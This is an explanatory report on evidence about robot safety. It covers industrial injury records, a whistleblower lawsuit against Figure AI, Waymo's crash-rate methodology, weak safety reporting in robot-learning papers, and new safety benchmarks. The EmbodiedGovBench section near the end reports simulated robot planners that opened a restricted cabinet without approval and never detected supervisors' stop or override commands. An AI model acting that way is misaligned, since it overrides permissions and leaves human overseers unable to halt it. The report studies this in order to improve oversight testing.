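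In 32 of the 41 deaths, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim. Thirty-four of the robots were fixed in place. Twenty-five of the deaths involved getting caught in running machinery, the most common type of event. In the first known robot-related death in the US, in 1979, a robot arm struck a worker at a car plant and kept running for half an hour before anyone found the body.

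Non-fatal injuries depend on whether the robot moves around. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe-injury reports that employers file with OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso |
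| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

They recommend collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs. A system that recognises only whole people could miss a hand reaching into the machine.

The largest set of records also includes milder injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched insurance claims for words such as "robot", "cobot" and the misspelling "robto". Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 matches and kept 1,076. The most common diagnoses were open wounds and bruises. About 85% of the claims involved no more than seven days off work.

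A few severe injuries accounted for much of the cost. The median claim cost $532 and the average $7,718. Claims from six workers who could never work again made up 0.6% of all claims and 49% of the total cost.

A test of contact forces would miss many of the Ohio injuries, because only 58% came from contact with objects or equipment. Another 21% came from overexertion, such as lifting parts while loading a robot, and 11% came from falls, slips and trips, which cost almost three times as much as the average claim. The robot had no power in at least 19% of cases.

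The study classes 76% of the claims as involving "collaborative" robots. This category covers applications such as welding, assembly and material handling, and the records often omit whether the robot was in a cage, so the figure doesn't show that robots designed to work without a fence are especially dangerous.

### Why these counts are not rates

Ohio's yearly injury claims fell by 51% over two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but they couldn't calculate injury rates without reliable employee numbers. Layne counted 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has probably fallen, but neither study measured how many hours people spent near robots.

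Both counts are also too low. Layne had to search written descriptions for keywords because the official injury codes had no separate category for robots. Claims Journal (2019) quotes NIOSH, the US workplace health institute, on the same problem, and CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* describes investigators in Washington state also relying on keyword searches. The Ohio claims data leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. This may be why the data include only one death from 2001 to 2020, while Layne found six in Ohio from 1992 to 2017.

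Other countries' records also cover mainly factories. In South Korea, 355 of the 369 robot accidents that injured operators from 2009 to 2019 happened in manufacturing, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

A count of robot injuries also omits the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes a study of US workplaces from 2005 to 2011 in which an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. That benefit may not carry over to homes, where a robot would mostly take over chores that are already fairly safe.

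None of the US injury records extends beyond 2022, and most concern machines that repeat a fixed routine. Rachman and colleagues report that about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and that forecasters expect around 82,000 in 2026. The injury studies therefore provide almost no evidence about humanoids run by learned policies.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most prominent safety claims about such a humanoid are allegations in a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a US federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure dismissed several safety concerns in its hurry to bring a humanoid to market. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) adds that he also alleges he warned executives the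 robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" and was fired in September, days after making his most detailed safety complaint.

The complaint also describes a malfunction that left a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, according to Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing*. Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. Figure denies the claims, says it fired Gruendel for poor performance and intends to contest the suit, according to Allmind's summary. No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported since, so the allegations remain untested in court.

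Even if a court accepted all of them, they would establish only how severe a blow could be, not how likely one is.

### How Waymo's crash rates compare with human drivers'

Self-driving cars have much better deployment records. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers. The comparison works as follows:

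1. Waymo takes its crashes from reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires. Companies must report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury.
2. It sorts the crashes by severity, using the worst injury to anyone involved, and divides each total by the miles driven.
3. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
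4. It gives more weight to the human figures from the areas where its own cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.
5. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% that NHTSA estimates nobody reports to the police.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
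| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Both columns count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing human crashes per mile with Waymo vehicles in crashes per mile would nearly double Waymo's apparent rate relative to human drivers.

The most severe category has the fewest events. The published figures imply about three serious crashes for Waymo, against 58 expected from human drivers. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably at least 85%. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance at the national death rate RAND used, which is too few for a useful comparison of deaths alone.

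Figures for single cities can mislead for the same reason. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles Waymo has driven there. Even if Waymo were no safer than human drivers, there would be a 15% chance of it having no serious crashes over that distance.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% rarer than expected, those involving pedestrians were 93% rarer, and rear-end ones were 48% rarer. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, counting those where the other driver was at fault.

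### Objections to the comparison

Waymo does the analysis itself, and Hawkins, a transport journalist, reported in March 2026 that some safety advocates call its data incomplete. But the crash reports are public and Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. An earlier version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, appeared in a scientific journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025).

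The correction for unreported crashes is uncertain because it applies a national estimate to a few cities. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The figures for serious injuries and airbags don't include this correction.

The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. To match Waymo, they would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver, which is a large but possible difference.

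The comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when it swerves and two other cars collide, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. If Waymo can't obtain a police report in time, it marks the severity as unknown instead of serious. This could matter with so few events, but the reduction would be about 90% even if the true number of serious crashes were six.

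The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and it includes no snowy cities or freeways. These gaps mainly limit where the result applies. For surface streets in these cities, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers is strong.

Evidence from deployment comes only after Waymo's cars have driven millions of miles on public roads. Waymo therefore uses a separate set of tests and arguments, called a safety case, to judge whether software is ready for release.

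### What robot records lack

| | Self-driving cars in the US | Robots at work | Robots at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Any contact causing damage or injury | Severe injuries, whatever the cause | No equivalent of the crash-reporting order |
| Measure of exposure | Miles without a human driver | Rarely public | Rarely public |
| Human baseline | Crashes per mile | Injuries per 100 workers, not per task | None for most chores |

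The reporting threshold determines which incidents a record includes. In at least a third of the crashes Waymo reports in each city, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. If household robots were subject to a similar reporting requirement, a bumped shin or a smashed plate would be recorded. Without one, the public may hear only about injuries serious enough to involve a hospital, a newspaper or a lawyer.

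The number of robots sold is a poor substitute for hours of use when measuring exposure. Suppose humanoids had caused one injury in 2024 and ten in 2026. By Rachman and colleagues' shipment figures, injuries per robot shipped would have fallen by about 70%. But if most of the 2024 robots stood in laboratories and the 2026 robots worked an hour a day beside people, the risk per hour could have risen or fallen. A useful record would give the hours each robot ran with someone within reach.

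A human baseline may be the hardest of the three to obtain. Police have recorded car crashes for decades, but nobody counts how many glasses people drop per thousand they put away, or how often a parent spills soup near a child. If a robot scalded someone once in 100,000 pans of soup, a family would need the rate for human cooks to tell whether the robot made their kitchen safer.

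## Why safety testing trails capability testing

Robot companies publish little about their failures, and research papers leave out much of the same information. No review appears to have counted how many robot-learning papers report collisions, force or damage. Several reviews have counted simpler omissions, such as not stating the number of trials, and their results suggest that weak safety reporting is part of a wider problem of incomplete reporting.

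### What papers leave out

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands state how many trials a success rate is based on. Of the 89 that tested a physical robot, 19 don't give the number, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval from their results. Among papers that give a number for each task or condition, the median is 15 trials. About two thirds of papers since 2025 state a count, up from three fifths before, but the counts haven't grown.

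Papers report even less about contact. Only 12% of those the review could classify report anything about whether contact was physically plausible, such as how far the fingers sank into the object. Ignoring this can inflate a success rate, because an object can't fall out of a simulated hand whose fingers have sunk into it. Actual reporting may be slightly better than these counts suggest, since the review can't distinguish a figure it missed from one a paper never gave.

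Papers on VLAs have similar gaps. *PhAIL* (2026) checked 13 papers that tested policies on physical robots between 2023 and 2025, usually with 10 to 20 trials per condition. None gave confidence intervals or compared policies on matched trials. The only exception in the comparison was the Toyota study of policies trained on hundreds of tasks, which did both.

Many claimed improvements are also hard to verify. Jiang and colleagues compared each new policy's average score with the previous best score given in the same paper. On LIBERO, only 19.8% of the claimed improvements are provably significant at the 5% level. The share is 19.7% on SimplerEnv (which recreates physical robot set-ups in simulation), 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0 (a benchmark for two-armed robots).

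The other improvements may still be real, because averages alone often can't show whether a policy improved. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 490 of 500 rollouts and a new one in 495 of the same 500. If the new policy fixed five failures and caused no new ones, two equally good policies would produce a result that favors the new one this strongly about 3% of the time. If it fixed all ten failures but failed in five rollouts that the old policy had completed, that probability would be 15%. A paper that publishes only the two averages doesn't show which happened.

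*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025. Most concerned physical safety, including ways to prevent collisions and handle falls, while fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or social effects. But the review included only safety studies, so it can't show how often papers about capability measure safety.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work up to April 2026 and found a shortage of safety benchmarks for robots that handle objects. The existing tests measured different things, with some checking plans and others checking safe success, recovery or the quality of contact.

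*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) sorts 21 groups of methods by the main work that remains to move them to a new robot. It places none under safety and recovery, and concludes that stopping safely after a failure and then recovering is not yet a central research target. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each group could have only one main category. A group that mainly needed work on its control interface would be placed under that category even if its safety was also untested. The three researchers who did the sorting also initially agreed on the main category for only 10 of the 21 groups.

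### Leaderboards and inherited metrics

The most common explanation for the lag is that leaderboards reward success. Their focus on success is well documented. RoboDojo's leaderboard lists only success rates and progress scores, and the BEHAVIOR Challenge ranks entries by the goal conditions they meet. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. They argue that researchers choose which benchmarks to report and tune their methods to lead on those, so new papers almost always claim the best score.

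These incentives may make researchers neglect safety, but that is only an inference, since there seems to be no survey of researchers on this. Tuning a policy for success could still make it less safe. Many policies plan a batch of movements from one camera image and carry them out before using the next, so larger batches can delay the robot's response to changes around it. On one group of LIBERO tasks, Ide and colleagues found that X-VLA succeeded in 58.2% of rollouts with batches of 5 movements and 93.6% with batches of 25.

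At LIBERO's 20 movements a second, the larger batch means the policy gets a new image every 1.25 seconds instead of every 0.25. This delay puts no one at risk in LIBERO, which contains no people. Near a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would need up to 2.6 metres of extra separation because of the delay if it relied on the policy to detect them. A leaderboard that scores only success would still rank the larger batch higher.

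Metrics can also stay in use after the task they were designed for has changed. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), the paper behind the VLN-SAFE benchmark, describes how this happened with robots that follow written directions through a building. The original task didn't involve steering around obstacles, so robots couldn't collide with them. Newer versions do, but the standard metrics still cover only whether the robot arrives, how efficient its path is and how closely it follows the intended route. This is better evidence of a cause than the general complaint about leaderboards, because the omission of collisions can be traced to the design of the original task.

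### Cost, simulators and sample sizes

Gao and colleagues point out that failures on physical robots are expensive. It is much less clear how much safety tests add to the cost of a benchmark. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that most benchmark papers don't report comparable budgets, working hours or robot time.

Cost is a poor explanation for the lack of safety scores in simulation, because a broken glass there costs nothing. Fan and colleagues showed that software can check a new rule on stored rollouts in seconds. Lai and colleagues argue that automation tends to shift work from building a benchmark to validating it, and this is probably true of safety rules too. A rule is quick to write, but experts need time to find a defensible limit and check for false alarms.

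Simulators can measure some kinds of harm. *CrossSafe* (2026), which tests safety filters that work across different robots, reports both the share of rollouts with a collision and the contact force in newtons, which comes from contact data the simulator already produces. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that a widely used set of simulated tasks includes one that computes how far objects overlap at every step, so the physics engine doesn't prevent papers from reporting it.

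Researchers still have to choose a useful way to summarize force readings. *CrossSafe* takes the median force over the moments of contact in each rollout, which can hide a single hard impact. For example, the median of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 500 newtons is 10 newtons.

People are a more convincing example of something missing from simulators. Most benchmarks in which robots handle objects include no people, and a realistic person is much harder to simulate than a cupboard. Such tests are still possible, since TouchSafeBench simulates a person sharing a home with a robot.

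Small tests can't rule out rare accidents, as the rule of three shows, but many violations are common enough to appear in them. In ForesightSafety-VLA, Lyu and colleagues found that the share of successes that were unsafe ranged from 12.5% for OpenVLA-OFT to 37.5% for ACT, an older policy. Even at the lower rate, a sample of 20 successes would have a 93% chance of including an unsafe one. The difficulty of measuring rare events therefore explains why nobody can certify a household robot from a benchmark, but not why most papers report no violations at all.

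### Standards, company secrecy and timing

Disagreement over thresholds is one obstacle to safety testing. Fan and colleagues left out a rule because they lacked a suitable limit. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* similarly struggles to justify its proposal to flag simulated fingers that sink more than 2 millimetres into an object. That limit is a convention from earlier work, and the average overlap in one dataset of recorded human grasps is 3.25 millimetres. Without a limit, it is hard to label an attempt safe or unsafe, but researchers can still publish the force or overlap and let readers apply their own limits.

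Kim and colleagues say that researchers typically study safe control, safe reinforcement learning, the alignment of AI models and industrial standards separately. This is plausible, but they don't measure it, for example by counting how often papers in one area cite another. There are also exceptions. Fan and colleagues took their force limit from a standard for contact between robots and people, and the ASIMOV-2.0 paper names a machinery standard as a goal. Some engineers may also see little reason to test the policy if a certified layer limits the whole robot.

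Many companies disclose too little for others to calculate how often their robots fail, as the gaps in Epoch AI's review show. The reasons are harder to establish. A company might fear lawsuits or competitors, or it might never have counted the failures.

Publishing such data is possible. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on 96 robots that made 9,834 attempts in a single run. It separates failed attempts from system errors and gives the time, type and affected robots for 30 fault incidents, or about one incident for every 330 attempts. These incidents are technical faults during supervised data collection, so they don't show how often robots damage property or hurt people at a customer's site.

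Robots may also have been too incapable for safety testing to seem urgent. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh et al., 2026) puts 44 policies and the tasks from four benchmarks on a single scale. It finds that RT-1, the best policy of 2022, could put an apple in a drawer about half the time, while a policy released in October 2026 would do so 95% of the time. From June 2026, the best policies also improved roughly ten times as fast as before. Most of the benchmarks that measure unsafe success also appeared in 2026, which is consistent with this explanation.

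This explanation accounts for unsafe successes better than unsafe failures. A robot that rarely finishes its task can still knock things over, and in Fan and colleagues' data, failed rollouts broke a rule far more often than successful ones. Papers outside robotics also often leave out failures. *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024) examined 100 papers and found that 78 gave no example of their system failing, although 74 reported some measure of performance. Habit therefore probably explains part of the lag, regardless of how capable robots are.

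### Safety benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The lag is shrinking. At least two robot safety benchmarks appeared in 2025 and at least 14 in 2026. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), for example, tests whether AI models can detect unsafe actions by household robots. The table gives the release month for some of these benchmarks.

| What the benchmark tests | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising hazards or avoiding dangerous tasks | ASIMOV (March), ASIMOV-2.0 (September) | HomeSafe-Bench (March), RoboHarm (September), WAtcher (November), HazardArena, TouchSafeBench, RoboRisk |
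| Damage or broken rules while handling objects | – | SafeVLA-Bench (June), ForesightSafety-VLA (June), SAFEMANIP, ManiGuard, SafeStage, OopsieVerse |
| Collisions while following directions | – | VLN-SAFE (October) |
| Permissions, recovery and human override | – | EmbodiedGovBench (April) |

Both totals are minimums, and the 2025 total is probably less complete. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) lists several other tests of robot planners, including IS-Bench and AGENTSAFE. Even so, the increase has partly eased the shortage that Kim and colleagues complained about. Their review stopped in April, before SafeVLA-Bench and ForesightSafety-VLA came out.

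A new benchmark has little effect if only its creators use it. Developers publish success rates; Yang and colleagues, for example, cite Anthropic's own figure of 65% on RoboDojo for Claude Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind has gone further by releasing the ASIMOV questions alongside its Gemini Robotics models, but those questions test judgement about hazards and don't measure physical outcomes such as how hard an arm hits a shelf.

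It is unclear whether any developer reports scores on an independent benchmark of physical safety when it launches a model. The figures for π0.5 on SafeVLA-Bench and ManiGuard come from the researchers who built those benchmarks, not from Physical Intelligence. Most of these benchmarks are less than a year old, so low uptake so far would be weak evidence that developers are avoiding them. If developers still report only success rates for models launched in 2027, the benchmarks' newness will be a much less convincing explanation.

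### Proposals for better reporting

The easiest proposal to adopt is to publish the result of every rollout. Jiang and colleagues want benchmarks with a fixed test set to require this, and to state how large an improvement must be to count as significant. Anyone could then compare two policies scene by scene. This alone would improve claims about success but not claims about safety. If the published files also included contact forces and object positions, other researchers could apply safety rules later. The files would be larger, and some teams may not want others to find violations they missed.

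Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend describing common and surprising failures and how often they happen. In their tests of six policies that handled a bowl, one policy missed the bowl nine times and three never did. These descriptions help people choose a policy, but each laboratory can define its own categories, so the results are hard to combine. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) recommends adding physical measures, such as maximum or average contact force, to reports of severity. These are easier to compare, although many physical robots lack the sensors to measure every contact.

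*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* proposes a protocol with minimum numbers of trials. Comparing two policies on three tasks would take 942 physical attempts, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs. No one has yet run the full protocol. Its adoption would also require reviewers to prefer 57 matched trials on one task to 20 unmatched trials on each of five, and the review found no sign that they do. A sequential test could reduce the number of trials needed.

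Ando's proposed card for deployment figures is useful mainly because it makes gaps visible, since a team has to write "not measured" where it has no figure. But a company could fill in the card using a flattering definition of intervention, or write "not measured" in every row. The card would be more useful if it also required definitions and raw counts, and if journals or buyers rejected cards that were mostly empty.

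### Testing override and recovery

EmbodiedGovBench tests whether people can control a robot and work out afterwards what it did. Qin and colleagues define seven areas:

- using only permitted abilities
- coping with degraded sensors or delays
- recovering from failures
- following rules in new settings
- remaining valid after software updates
- responding to human override
- keeping a complete record.

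In one example, a robot has to fetch a mug but needs a supervisor's approval to open a cabinet of fragile items. One planner opens the cabinet without asking and finds the mug. Another asks, waits 1.2 seconds for approval, and then opens the cabinet and finds the mug. Both complete the task, but only the second follows the rules.

One experiment tested four planners in 125 simulated household scenarios, 25 for each of five areas. A planner with added checks had the best overall governance score, 0.94 out of 1, but completed only 69.6% of tasks. The other three completed 88–90% and scored between 0.58 and 0.72.

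The override scenarios show especially clearly why success rate is a poor measure of safety. In each one, a supervisor told the robot to stop, change how it did the task or abandon a series of actions. Two planners never detected these commands and completed the task in all 25 scenarios. The planner with added checks detected and followed every command, but its success rate was 52%, so a leaderboard based on success would rank it below the other two.

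The benchmark's own measures can also be misleading. Response delay is meaningful only for robots that respond, yet the two planners that never noticed a command received a delay of zero, the best possible value, while the planner that obeyed received 0.5. The recovery test did not distinguish between the four planners, which all scored at least 0.997 for recovery even though they completed only 44–48% of those tasks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios didn't test recovery hard enough.

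The benchmark's creators raise several other objections to it. Nobody has shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in deployment. The benchmark favours systems that keep detailed records, developers could tune their systems to it, and the 22 weights in the scoring formula have no empirical basis. The four planners ranked in the same order under three sets of weights, which partly answers the objection about weights. However, the best planner had added checks for permissions, degraded conditions and updates, which are much the same things the benchmark scores. Its lead therefore shows that the scoring detects these checks, but not that the checks would prevent accidents.

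Two of the other planners are simplified imitations of published systems, and none of the tests involved a physical robot. When someone presses the stop button on a kitchen robot, its arm keeps moving while it brakes and may spill the hot soup it is carrying. A physical test would need to measure how long the robot takes to stop after the command, how far it moves in that time, and what happens to whatever it is holding.
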